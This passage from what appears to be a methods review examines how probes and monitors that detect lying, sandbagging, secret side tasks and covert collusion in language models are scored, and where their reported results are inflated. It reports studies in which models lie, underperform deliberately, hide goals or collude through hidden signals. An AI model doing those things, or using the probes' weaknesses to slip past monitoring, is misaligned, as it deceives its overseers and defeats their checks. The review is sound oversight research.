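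Control tasks are harder to use for honesty because they suit properties of words, and Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Unlike words, replies usually don't recur in the test set, so if every reply gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new replies better than chance. Selectivity is then just the probe's margin over chance on the real labels.

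Random labels are a useful control when they are assigned to something that recurs across examples, such as position in the text. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* predict whether a state taken from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when researchers insert it into a run without reasoning. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the position. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so that only position helps predict the label. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this second control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 on LLaMA 3.1 8B. A similar control for a deception probe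 would shuffle the labels among replies on the same topic.

### Can any baseline settle the question?

In *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) argue that no baseline can show that a probe reads more than the text. They trained probes to identify a word's neighbours from that word's activations in BERT, an early language model. In the best layer, the probe identified the next word 62.3% of the time, compared with at most 12% before BERT had mixed in any context. A probe for grammar could therefore be learning its task from the neighbouring words, as an ordinary text classifier would. They call this explanation the context-only hypothesis.

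The usual baselines can't rule out the possibility that a probe reads only the text. Random word vectors and random labels test only for memorisation, and vectors for single words contain no information about neighbouring words. An untrained network does mix in that information, but a probe might do better on a trained network only because the information is stored in a form that is easier to use. A decisive baseline would have to match the trained model in everything except the property in question, and Kunz and Kuhlmann doubt that anyone can find one without fully understanding the model.

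Critics of probing had pointed out that untrained networks often score about as well as trained ones. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) offers a partial reply. It found that in almost all of the 17 datasets examined, many test items also appeared in the training data. In one dataset for recognising names, memorising the training labels was enough for 87% of the test items. On the full test set, the paper's figures imply that a linear probe was about 97% accurate on BERT and 83% on an untrained copy. Without the repeated items, the accuracies were 88% and 54%, so repetition had hidden much of the difference. On a few datasets, however, a linear probe still did about as well on the untrained network as on the trained one.

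This restores some value to the untrained baseline, but it doesn't refute the context-only hypothesis, because a trained model that merely stored neighbouring words better would produce the same gap. Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that a probe's score shows how easily a classifier can learn the task from the activations. That is enough for a monitor, which only has to beat the alternatives available to its users, but it doesn't establish that a model encodes deception as such.

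### When difficulty explains the score

Papers often report that probes predict with 80% to 90% accuracy whether a model will answer correctly. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested how much of this accuracy is possible without activations. The 784 questions fall into three categories. Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 62% of those about well-known facts, 33% of those about obscure facts, and 20% of those about events after its training data ended. One baseline used word counts. The others started with simple features, such as the question's length and the year it mentions, then added its subject, and finally its category.

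| What the probe predicts for Qwen3-1.7B | Always the larger class | Best baseline | Probe | Gain over best baseline |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct answer, all questions | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
| Correct answer, questions on earlier events | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 |
| Correct answer, obscure facts | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |
| Refusal rather than a wrong answer | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |

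In the second row, the probe's accuracy is 32 points above always predicting the larger class but only 3 points above the best baseline. On all questions, the gain over the best baseline was 1.7 points for Gemma 2 2B and 2.4 for Llama 3.2 3B, so in all three small models the activations added little once the baseline included the category. This baseline is demanding because a person assigned the categories according to how hard the questions should be. But a text baseline can also be too weak. For Llama on earlier events, the best text baseline was 79.4% accurate, below the 80.7% from always predicting "correct". A probe should have to beat the higher of the two.

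The gains aren't small for every small model and dataset. On evenly split samples from two other sets of factual questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, Llama's probe beat the best baseline by 24.9 and 21.3 points, while Qwen's beat it by 4.4 and 9.6. Someone who tested only Qwen on the first dataset could have concluded that small models carry almost no sign of their own errors.

The choice of baseline also changed the result in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026). A looped model runs each token through the same layers several times. Kirin used a probe on the activations from the first 48 tokens of such a model's reasoning on logic puzzles to predict whether the final answer would be right. The test included only responses that hadn't stated a conclusion by that point. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features, which measured the model's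 confidence in the tokens it wrote. Adding the activations to the surface features raised AUROC by 0.243 (95% interval 0.129 to 0.365).

Models get hard puzzles wrong more often, and token confidence doesn't measure difficulty well. Prompt length and the number of proof steps gave an AUROC of 0.686 without activations. Kirin therefore generated 1,164 new puzzles and added six facts about each puzzle to the baseline. Activations raised AUROC by 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) over this baseline, compared with 0.153 over token confidence alone.

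Some of that drop may come from a correction to the method. The earlier version compressed 24,576 activation values and a few surface features together, which left the surface features with almost no weight, so the "combined" probe was in effect a probe on activations alone. The corrected version compresses only the activations and adds the surface features afterwards.

Kirin also compared right and wrong answers to the same puzzle, so difficulty was identical within each pair. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs (64% to 83%), so it detected something besides difficulty. But it did no better than a word-count classifier given the same 48 tokens, which scored the right answer higher in 75% of pairs.

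Stronger text readers gave inconsistent results. On the first set of puzzles, a fine-tuned DeBERTa language model had an AUROC of 0.770, level with the probe, but a fine-tuned Qwen model had only 0.552. DeBERTa's AUROC fell to 0.523 when Kirin labelled each answer by the first conclusion it stated instead of the last. Whether a probe beats a text baseline can depend heavily on which text reader is used.

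Researchers can also remove the text that reveals the behaviour and measure how much the probe's performance drops. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* did this for probes that detect bias, sycophancy and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Filtering out the revealing text, which included system prompts and written reasoning, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. On models trained for the study to behave in these ways without mentioning it, AUROC was 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in unfiltered tests.

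The sandbagging probe's AUROC of 0.51 is near chance, so there is no sign that the probe could work without such evidence. But the missing text may not explain the whole difference, because trained models may differ from prompted ones in more than their wording, as Cooney and colleagues found for lying.

### A case where probes beat text readers

A classifier that relies on obvious clues should do badly when those clues point to the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to test probes that predict what a user's request requires. The probes make three yes-or-no predictions: whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs a calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world, such as a booking. A request counts as correctly classified only if all three predictions are right.

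Half of the training requests came in sets of eight. Each set used one scenario and had one request for each combination of answers, so that topic alone couldn't reveal the labels. There was also a test set of 220 misleading requests. One quotes a report titled "Current Stock" and asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests that the model must look up live data, but the number is already in the request.

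| Classifier | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probes on four models | 92.5–94.8% | 58.2–62.3% |
| Word counts | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Word and character sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |

The probes beat the best baseline by 7 to 9 points on ordinary requests and by 20 to 24 points on misleading ones. This is good evidence that they use more than the clues available to these three baselines. But they lost about a third of their accuracy on the misleading requests, so they partly rely on misleading clues. A fine-tuned language model might also have done better than the baselines, as DeBERTa sometimes did on the logic puzzles.

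A language model that reads the text is a natural baseline for a monitoring probe, but the comparison is fair only if both judge the same cases. In one of the tests in *Telling FIBS*, the probe scored every step of an agent's work, while the text monitors scored only every fourth step and the last one to save money. The paper therefore reports a separate comparison on the shared steps. Some commercial models also refused to score certain steps, or their providers blocked the request. For some monitors, the paper gives these steps the highest suspicion score, which helps the monitor if refusals are concentrated on sabotage and hurts it if they aren't.

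### Chance is a distribution

A probe that knows nothing has an AUROC of 0.5 only on average. In any one test set, luck will put it somewhat above or below. For n₁ positive and n₀ negative cases with random scores and no ties, the standard error, which measures the typical size of this deviation, is

√[(n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12·n₁·n₀)]

With 20 deceptive and 180 honest replies, the standard error of a useless probe's AUROC is √(201/43,200), or about 0.068. Roughly one useless probe in twenty would have an AUROC above 0.61. The size of the smaller class affects this error most. Adding any number of honest replies would lower it only to 0.065, while an even split of the same 200 replies would lower it to 0.041.

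Choosing among probes by their test scores makes luck look like skill. Someone who can reverse a probe's ranking, as with the unsupervised probes discussed earlier, will never report an AUROC below 0.5. Someone who tries every layer and reports the best one gains even more. The figures below assume normally distributed errors and 20 positives with 180 negatives:

| What the researcher reports | Average AUROC without any information | Exceeded 5% of the time |
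|---|---:|---:|
| One probe, fixed in advance | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| The better of its two signs | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| The best of 32 independent layers | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| The best of 32 layers and both signs | 0.66 | 0.72 |

An AUROC of 0.65 at a layer chosen in advance would be fairly strong evidence, since chance would produce a score that high only 1.4% of the time. If the layer were instead chosen as the best of 32 independent layers, chance would produce a score that high 36% of the time.

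A model's layers aren't independent. Each layer adds to the activations it receives from the one before, so neighbouring layers contain much of the same information and their probes tend to be right by chance on the same examples. If all 32 probes gave identical scores, picking the best one would not raise the AUROC. If every pair of layers' AUROCs had a correlation of 0.8, the best would average about 0.56, compared with 0.64 for independent layers.

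A permutation test accounts for these correlations even though nobody knows them in advance. The researcher shuffles the labels, repeats the whole procedure and records the score that would have been reported, then does this many times. If 20 of 999 shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is (20 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.021.

Each repetition has to include the choice of layer and sign. Otherwise the test compares the best of 32 real results with one arbitrary shuffled result. If the probes at all 32 layers were useless and their results were independent, such a test would give a "significant" result at the 5% level about 81% of the time. Choosing the layer on separate validation data, as Choo and colleagues did, avoids the problem because luck in the validation set doesn't carry over to the test set.

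Kazei ran a permutation test that included the choice of layer. With shuffled labels, the best layer still beat a word-count baseline by 0.6 points of accuracy on average and by more than 1.3 points in 5% of cases. Kazei therefore doesn't count gains of about one point as evidence, including Llama's 0.9-point gain on an evenly split version of the first dataset.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, fit each probe 100 times on random subsets of the data, do the same with shuffled labels, and test whether the average accuracies differ. They also require a difference of at least five points. This margin matters because, with enough repeated fits, even a trivial difference in averages becomes statistically significant. They based it on the word just before a sentence becomes ungrammatical, where there is nothing to detect and the differences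 ranged from −2.6 to +1.7 points.

A single shuffled probe is a much weaker check, but it can reveal a problem. In another experiment, Kirin trained probes to pick the best of several finished answers, which a random choice would do 28% of the time. Probes with shuffled labels scored 33% to 42%, and Kirin couldn't find out why. Kirin used validation data to choose each probe's settings from 36 options, which could have raised these scores if the validation labels weren't shuffled. Whatever the cause, 28% was too low a baseline. The weakest real probe scored 12 points above it but only 6 points above its own shuffled control.

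### Related cases in training and test data

All these comparisons can fail if cases in the test set are related to cases in the training set. Suppose a model answers each question four times and is usually right all four times or wrong all four times. If a researcher splits the answers at random, most test questions will also appear in training. The probe can then match a test question to its label from training, which won't work for new questions. A grouped split prevents this by putting all the answers to a question in the same set.

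Kirin reports that random splits inflated the results of an earlier paper, and now splits by question. Kazei's questions come from 21 files of templates, including one about who won the physics Nobel Prize in different years. Kazei doesn't group them, so similar questions can appear in both the training and test sets. Kazei expects this overlap to help the text baselines at least as much as the probe. If so, the overlap doesn't exaggerate the probe's advantage, but both accuracies could still be higher than they would be on new kinds of questions.

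Confidence intervals have to account for the same groups. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing a new sample from the test data, in which some cases repeat and others are missing, and recalculating the score. Drawing whole questions with all their answers gives a realistic interval, because drawing single answers would treat near copies as independent evidence. If four answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of their average accuracy is about 1.6 times what it would be for independent answers. To estimate a gain over a baseline, both classifiers should be scored on the same draws, since an easy sample raises both scores.

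Some intervals leave out most of the uncertainty in a probe's gain over a text baseline. For each comparison, Kazei drew 30 subsamples evenly split between right and wrong answers and reported the range of gains, which was 5.2 to 19.5 points for Llama on earlier events. But Llama got only 57 of those questions wrong, and every subsample included all 57, so the range can't show how much the result depends on them. A bootstrap over questions, which used a fixed layer and a simpler text baseline, gave an interval of −2.0 to 8.5 points. Kazei therefore treats the gain as suggestive rather than established.

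A bootstrap over questions usually keeps the division into training and test folds fixed. Kirin recomputed the gain of 0.053 on the second set of puzzles with 31 different assignments of questions to the folds used to tune the probe. The gain stayed between 0.052 and 0.064, but its interval excluded zero in only 16 of the 31 cases.

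## How do papers on honesty and deception report their probes?

Readers can apply the checks above only if a paper gives its class shares, threshold and baselines. The twelve studies below, from 2025 and 2026, show what researchers report in practice. They came from a list of leads on lie detection and related traits, not a systematic search, so their reporting may not be typical of the field.

Seven of the studies are about lying or secret cooperation. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) trained linear probes with many different pairs of honest and dishonest instructions. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compared seven kinds of probe on four types of lie. The probes in *Telling FIBS* were trained on 163,016 conversations, half of which contain a statement that the model should know is false. *Among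 Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) had models play a game in which hidden impostors deceive the other players. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) looked for agents that secretly work together. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) examined what an auditor needs to catch a model's lies. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, fine-tuned language models to judge whether they had lied. These detectors aren't probes, but scoring them raises the same questions.

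The other five studies concern related traits. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) sorts statements into true, false and neither, using conformal prediction, which lets a classifier abstain when it is unsure. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) detects made-up answers to questions in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. *Do You Trust Me?* (Yeo, Churina and Jaidka, 2026) predicts whether readers found a product review trustworthy. *Artificial Impressions* (Deas and McKeown, 2025) studies whether a model encodes a user as warm or competent. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) studies the motives that a model attributes to a whistleblower.

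In the table, "not stated" means the paper omits the item, while a dash means only that the table gives no value. The last column shows the score expected from guessing.

| Study | Property | Main metric | Class shares, training → test | Threshold rule | Baselines | Headline score | No-information score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopkins and colleagues | lying | AUROC | 50% → 50% lies | none | asking the model | 0.95 on trained lie types, 0.70–0.75 on others | 0.50 |
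| Natarajan and colleagues | deception | AUROC | 50% → 50–75% deceptive in nine of ten sets | none | standard instructions | 0.797 | 0.50 |
| Moustafa and colleagues | lying | AUROC | not stated | 0.5, for recall | probe trained on the test type | 0.47 (logistic probe, average) | 0.50 |
| *Telling FIBS* | knowing falsehoods | AUROC, recall at 1% false positives | 50% false → – | 99th percentile of test negatives | text monitors, self-report | 0.987 (AUROC, sabotage) | 0.50 |
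| Golechha and Garriga-Alonso | deception in a game | AUROC | – → 29% impostors at the start | – | probes trained on the game | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Rose and colleagues | collusion | AUROC | – | – | models reading the transcript | 0.99–1.00 | 0.50 |
| Goyal and colleagues | lying | AUROC | – | – | reply text only | – | 0.50 |
| Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad | true, false or neither | MCC | largest class 38–43% | conformal prediction | prompting, other probes | shown in charts | 0 |
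| Singh | faithful answers | AUROC | 61% → under 1% faithful (Mistral, English to Hinglish) | none | probe trained on Hinglish | 0.876–0.991 | 0.50 |
| Yeo and colleagues | trustworthiness | accuracy, F1 | about 55% "high" (inferred) | not stated | nonlinear probes | accuracy 0.62–0.67, F1 0.66–0.69 | accuracy 0.55, F1 0.71 |
| Deas and McKeown | warmth, competence | F1 | 48% warm, 52% competent | – | word counts | 0.75–0.90, 0.75–0.85 | 0.65, 0.68 |
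| Wu and Shi | attributed motives | reading on an anchored scale | 25% per motive → no labels | none | the model's own ratings | duty: 0.69 inside, 1.18 reported | none |

### Balanced by design

Several researchers deliberately balanced their classes. Natarajan and colleagues paired each factual sentence with an honest and a dishonest instruction, which splits the training set evenly. *Telling FIBS* balanced its classes exactly, controlled for text length and number of messages, and capped each of its 28 sources at 8,000 conversations. Wu and Shi used 70 everyday events in four versions each. The versions differ only in the sentence that states the person's motive, so a probe can't use class frequency or topic to predict the label.

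Balanced classes make the no-information score easy to work out, but they don't show how common the behaviour is. In the situations that Hopkins and colleagues designed to elicit lies, the lie rate ranged from 20% for one large Qwen model to 42% for GPT-OSS-120B. The rate also varied by type of lie. Every model lied in more than 76% of sandbagging cases but in less than about 32% of sycophancy cases.

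Such differences can give a detector an advantage even if the classes are balanced overall. Suppose a test set contains equal numbers of replies from two situations, with lie rates of 76% and 32%. A detector that recognises only the situation and gives every reply in it the same score has an AUROC of 0.72. The test set is already 54% lies, so balancing the total would hardly change the AUROC, but balancing lies and truths within each situation would lower it to 0.50. Hopkins and colleagues report a 50/50 split for the data as a whole.

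Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad kept their classes unequal and scored their probes by MCC, which averages zero for guessing but still depends on the class shares. "Neither" statements, which are about invented places, drugs and words, make up 14% of their medical dataset, 24% of the one on cities and 41% of the one on word definitions. A probe that separated true from false statements perfectly but labelled half of the "neither" statements true and half false would have an MCC of 0.77, 0.66 and 0.51 on the three datasets. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad gave the older true-or-false probes a way to abstain, so those probes weren't quite this limited. But they often confidently labelled "neither" statements true or false, and how much this lowers their MCC depends on how many such statements a dataset has.

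Wu and Shi compare the probe's reading with the model's own rating instead of reporting classification scores. Both are on a scale where 0 represents texts that state the opposite motive and 1 represents texts that state the motive itself. In a story where a whistleblower reported fraud inside the clinic, the probe's reading for duty was 0.69 and the model's rating was 1.18. Wu and Shi conclude that the model reports more duty than it represents. Class shares can't distort this comparison, but it depends on the texts that anchor the scale, so they checked whether the readings rise when the story states a motive outright. The reading for intent to harm rose to between 0.90 and 1.01, as it should, but the reading for self-interest reached only 0.57 to 0.68.

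### AUROC first, thresholds later

Eight of the twelve studies use AUROC as their main metric. Hopkins and colleagues explain that accuracy depends on the threshold, which may be badly placed if a model's probabilities are poorly calibrated. Moustafa and colleagues say they aim to measure how well activations separate honest from deceptive replies, not to build a finished monitor. They acknowledge that real lie detectors need strict limits on false positives, but leave that to future work.

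AUROC is a good metric for comparing what activations contain. But Moustafa and colleagues also report recall at a threshold of 0.5, without the false positive rate, and use it to argue about which layers give a more stable decision boundary. Recall alone can't show how stable a boundary is. One of their probes had a recall of 1.00 but an AUROC of only 0.54.

These two numbers are enough to put a lower limit on the missing false positive rate. An ROC curve never falls as it moves to the right, so beyond the point for the chosen threshold it stays at or above the recall at that point. The area under the curve is therefore at least TPR × (1 − FPR), which gives

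FPR ≥ 1 − AUROC / TPR

The probe with perfect recall must have flagged at least about 46% of honest replies. Another probe, with a recall of 0.97 and an AUROC of 0.62, flagged at least 36% of them. On a different type of lie, a probe with an AUROC of 0.61 had a recall of 0.00 because nearly all its scores were below the threshold of 0.5. In these results, recall mostly depends on where the threshold fell among the scores.

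Averaging AUROC over datasets can also hide large differences between them. The logistic probe's average of 0.47 is close to chance, but it includes 0.84 on one type of lie and 0.13 on another, both from the deeper of the two layers tested. In the type that scored 0.13, a model falsely denies knowing how to do something dangerous, and the probe ranks most of those lies below honest replies.

A probe's AUROC can stay high while its precision falls sharply, as Singh's results illustrate. Mistral answered 60.9% of English questions faithfully but under 1% of Hinglish questions. A probe trained on the English answers still had an AUROC of 0.939 on the Hinglish ones, which Singh calls reassuring for people who build such detectors. If the scores in each class are normally distributed with the same spread and the threshold lies midway between the class means, this AUROC implies that the probe misjudges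 14% of each class. At that error rate, 91% of the answers it labels faithful in English would be faithful, but at most 6% would be in Hinglish.

Rose and colleagues mention a similar problem in follow-up work on their benchmark. When colluding agents knew about the monitoring, the probes still ranked cases about as well, but the share of collusion they caught at a fixed threshold could fall sharply.

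### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

*Telling FIBS* reports both AUROC and recall at a 1% false positive rate, and the probes' lead over monitors looks much larger in recall. On SHADE-Arena, a test in which agents secretly pursue a second task, the strongest probes had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. A reader who saw only the AUROCs would probably judge the two about equal, although, as mentioned earlier, the best probe's recall on one agent was 25 to 28 points higher than that of the monitor Kimi K3.

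The researchers set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of the harmless steps in the test data itself. Every detector then has the same false positive rate, so the comparison is fair, but users would have to set the threshold on other data and might get a different rate. The researchers also warn that false positives may be a problem in realistic use.

Before reading the activations, the researchers add a follow-up question to the transcript, and its wording can affect the score. On the second test, BashArena, they asked about "a hidden side task" because less specific questions led to false positives on long runs. That wording describes exactly what the test contains, but a company monitoring real agents might not know what to ask. On SHADE-Arena, changing the question moved AUROC by up to 0.06 even for the larger Qwen models. The probes' lead over the best text monitor on BashArena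 was only 0.004.

The choice of baseline matters more when the lie can't be detected from the transcript. *Telling FIBS* tested eight models trained to have a hidden goal and deny it. Its most flexible probe design had an AUROC above 0.90 for five of them, but only 0.63 for a model trained to do badly at mathematics. The probe's median over the eight models was 0.908, compared with 0.913 for a much simpler method that compares how likely the model is to admit or deny having lied when asked. Unlike a text monitor, this method uses the model itself, so the result is still evidence that the model carries the information, but it gives no reason to prefer the probe.

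Goyal and colleagues compare detectors with increasing access to the model. The first sees only the reply. They then add the probabilities of its words, followed by the activations of one layer after another, starting from the last. For detecting lies, the last layer's activations were crucial and earlier layers added little. On types of lie absent from training, more access sometimes made the detector worse. For each combination of access, data and detector size, they keep the best test score over a range of detector designs, which makes all the scores somewhat too high. This bias may differ between levels of access, so it could also affect the comparison.

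### Recalculating two unspecified F1 scores

Yeo and colleagues trained a separate probe on each attention head, the small units within a layer that move information between tokens, and reported the best head in each of three models. They give an accuracy and an "F1" without saying which kind. They don't give class shares either, but two of their other tables make it possible to work these out. Both tables cover the models' own answers about which reviews were trustworthy. One gives the weighted F1 and the other gives the F1 of each class. For Qwen, the F1 scores are 0.630 for "low" and 0.460 for "high", and the weighted F1 is 0.536. If a is the share of "low" reviews,

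0.630a + 0.460(1 − a) = 0.536

so a is about 0.45. The other models' figures give nearly the same answer, which means that about 55% of the reviews are "high". The calculations below assume that the probes' test set of about 280 reviews has the same shares.

Qwen's best probe had an accuracy of 0.618 and an F1 of 0.688. With classes this close to even, neither weighted nor macro F1 can be more than about 0.01 above accuracy, so 0.688 must be the F1 of a single class. That is presumably "high", the class coded as 1. Labeling every review "high" would give an F1 of 0.71.

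| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy (recalculated) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.618 | 0.688 | 0.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.669 | 0.674 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.665 | 0.664 | 0.67 |
| Always "high" | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

All three probes have a lower F1 than the guesser, as do the nonlinear probes that Yeo and colleagues tried as a check (0.678 to 0.691). F1 ranks Qwen's probe first, although it is the least accurate of the three, because F1 for the "high" class rewards labeling more reviews "high". Qwen's probe gives that label to about two thirds of the reviews, while the other two each give it to fewer than half. The recalculated balanced accuracies show that the probes carry some information about trustworthiness. A reader who compares their F1 scores with the guesser's would therefore underrate them, and one who assumes a baseline of 0.50 would overrate them.

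Choosing the best head adds to the uncertainty. The Qwen model has 28 layers of 28 heads, or 784 probes. If all of them were useless and their errors independent, the best would average about 0.60 accuracy on 280 reviews and would reach 0.618 about 8% of the time. Heads in one model are related, which makes such a chance result less likely, but Qwen's result alone is weak evidence. The other two models have 1,024 heads each, and chance can't plausibly explain their accuracies above 0.66.

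The probes do better in the second recalculation. Deas and McKeown had models write messages from users with given traits, such as "friendly and meticulous", and trained probes to recover whether the trait was warm or cold, or competent or incompetent. They also report an F1 without naming the kind, but give the number of messages in each class. Labelling every message "warm" would give an F1 of 0.65, and labelling every message "competent" would give 0.68. The best probes scored 0.75 to 0.90 for warmth and 0.75 to 0.85 for competence, so they beat the guesser whichever kind of F1 the paper used.

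The word-count classifier is a harder baseline, and the probes beat it at most layers. Each pair of traits produced 20 messages. If messages from the same pair appear in both the training and test data, the probes and the word-count classifier could both do worse on new traits than on the test data.

Deas and McKeown also conclude that models' own reports of their impressions are unreliable. When asked directly for an impression of "me", the models answered correctly only 48% to 57% of the time. But they strongly tended to answer "warm" and "competent", and always giving the same answer on nearly balanced data yields an accuracy close to 50%. Comparing the probabilities of the two answers might show that these reports contain more information than their accuracy suggests, as with the activation oracles that nearly always answered "No".

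### Familiar and unfamiliar types of lie

Hopkins and colleagues give the clearest warning about headline scores. They put open-weight models in 12 situations that encourage lying, such as speaking for a company that has recalled a product, or keeping a chess rating low to avoid being shut down. They compared each model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral prompts, and used GPT-5 to review the candidate lies. This produced about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. They then fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to classify whether a transcript contained a lie, training on half of the lie types and testing on the rest.

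Fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but on other types AUROC levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the same model without fine-tuning. The difference would be even larger for a monitor with few false alarms. If scores were normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 would catch half of the lies at a 1% false positive rate, while one with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.75 would catch 6% to 9%.

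More varied training data didn't help. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples and was limited to the types of deception in the training data. Detectors transferred better between situations that looked similar on the surface. One trained on false claims of being unable to do a task also worked on deliberate underperformance at chess, which involves a false claim of inability too, but detectors trained on factual lies didn't work on role-play. Asking a larger model often worked better than fine-tuning a smaller one, and Qwen3-235B had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 without fine-tuning.

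Hopkins and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the failure. A model may have no access to the real cause of its answer, so it makes up an explanation without hiding anything. Some of the labelled lies may be reflexes, such as agreeing with a user when unsure. Playing a role may also temporarily change what the model believes. In each case, a detector could still do well on familiar types of labelled lies by learning to recognize the situation.

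The labels are also uncertain. The review by GPT-5 changed about 25% of them, and its verdicts matched those of a human annotator in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the type, with only five to ten examples of each. If 20% of the final labels in each class were wrong, a detector that recognised real lies perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.80, because it would disagree with the wrong labels. A score of 0.95 would then mean that the detector had learned some of the judge's mistakes. The samples are too small to show whether this happened, but learning the judge's mistakes is another way for a detector to do well only on the types of lie it trained on.

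Probes also score higher when they are tested on data like their training data. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on part of each of their ten test datasets, and these probes scored an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of them. Their standard probe, trained on simple facts, averaged 0.689. In tests by Moustafa and colleagues, probes trained on the same type of lie they were tested on averaged 0.93, while the other probes averaged at most 0.48. An AUROC for lie detection therefore means little unless the paper also reports how closely the lies in the test resembled those in training.

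*Telling FIBS* is evidence that the gap can be narrowed. Its probes were trained mostly on conversations with artificial follow-up questions, yet they worked on sabotage by agents. Their performance was still improving at the largest amount of training data tested. Compared with Hopkins and colleagues, *Telling FIBS* used more varied data, detected a narrower property (statements the model believes to be false) and read activations instead of training the model to answer. Nobody has yet separated the effects of these differences.

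### Scores that are too high and scores that nobody can judge

Two of the headline results in this literature are inflated. Apollo Research's probe had a reported detection rate of 96%, but this fell to 73.2% when the UK AI Security Institute set the threshold correctly. Natarajan and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.797 for probes aimed at particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. However, they ran all of these probes on each dataset and reported only the best one's score. Users couldn't pick the best probe this way without labelled examples of the lies they want to catch.

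The size of the inflation is harder to establish. On the sandbagging dataset, with 74 honest and 127 deceptive replies, the best of 16 independent useless probes would have an average AUROC of about 0.57. Luck with this test set therefore can't explain all of the reported gain from 0.518 to 0.657. Many of the 16 actual probes also gave highly correlated scores, which reduces how much luck could raise the best score. It is fairer to compare the standard probe with the single probe that Natarajan and colleagues chose using separate validation examples. That probe also beat the standard one on average, though by less.

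Natarajan and colleagues' largest gain, an increase in AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697, is unusual because the standard probe ranked the replies backwards. Reversing its scores would already have given 0.626. They describe the gain as 86%, but percentage gains make little sense for a metric on which guessing scores 0.50. They also call it a substantial reduction in false positives, which AUROC doesn't measure. If scores were normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, a probe with an AUROC of 0.697 would catch only about 6% of lies at a 1% false positive rate.

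The papers give too little information to tell whether other scores are too high. In three of the ten datasets used by Natarajan and colleagues, the class counts don't add up to the stated total. The largest is said to have 1,136 replies, of which 878 are honest and 22 deceptive. If 22 is correct, a useless probe's AUROC would typically be 0.06 above or below 0.5, but if all 258 replies that aren't honest are deceptive, the difference would be only 0.02.

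Singh's highest AUROC, 0.991, is for Mistral, with at most 22 faithful answers, so each one makes up at least 4.5% of that class. Singh warns that such scores are noisy and could be too optimistic. Singh also counts an answer as faithful if it shares enough words with a reference answer. A correct answer in English would share almost no words with a reference in Hindi, so it would be labeled as made up. If many answers were like that, the probe could have scored well by detecting the language of the answer.

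In the game studied by Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, the prompt tells each impostor its role, and the label for deception nearly coincides with that role. A search for the words "You are an Impostor" in the prompt might do about as well as the probe, which had an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC for lying was lower, at 0.94, but a probe that detected only the role would also score lower on lying, because impostors sometimes tell the truth. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their probes might work for such uninteresting reasons.

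Rose and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 for the best method on each model when the agents collude through hidden signals in a card game. Luck is unlikely to produce scores that high, and the task is hard for text monitors. A Claude model that had seen examples of collusion caught 11 of 20 colluding runs. But Rose and colleagues tried several ways of combining the agents' scores, and none was consistently best, so someone with a new group of agents wouldn't know which to use. The best score also doesn't show how much lower the AUROC would be with the wrong method.

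Yeo and colleagues also rank psychological traits by the best F1 that any head achieves, and conclude that models most robustly encode traits central to trust, such as fairness and certainty. They counted ratings of 3 or more on a five-point scale as positive and the rest as negative, so the share of positives probably differs a lot between traits. Labelling everything positive gives an F1 of 0.89 for a trait with 80% positives and 0.46 for one with 30%. Without each trait's share of positives, a reader can't tell whether the ranking reflects what the models encode or how often reviewers gave ratings of 3 or more.

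## Does a probe's score show whether a model represents honesty?

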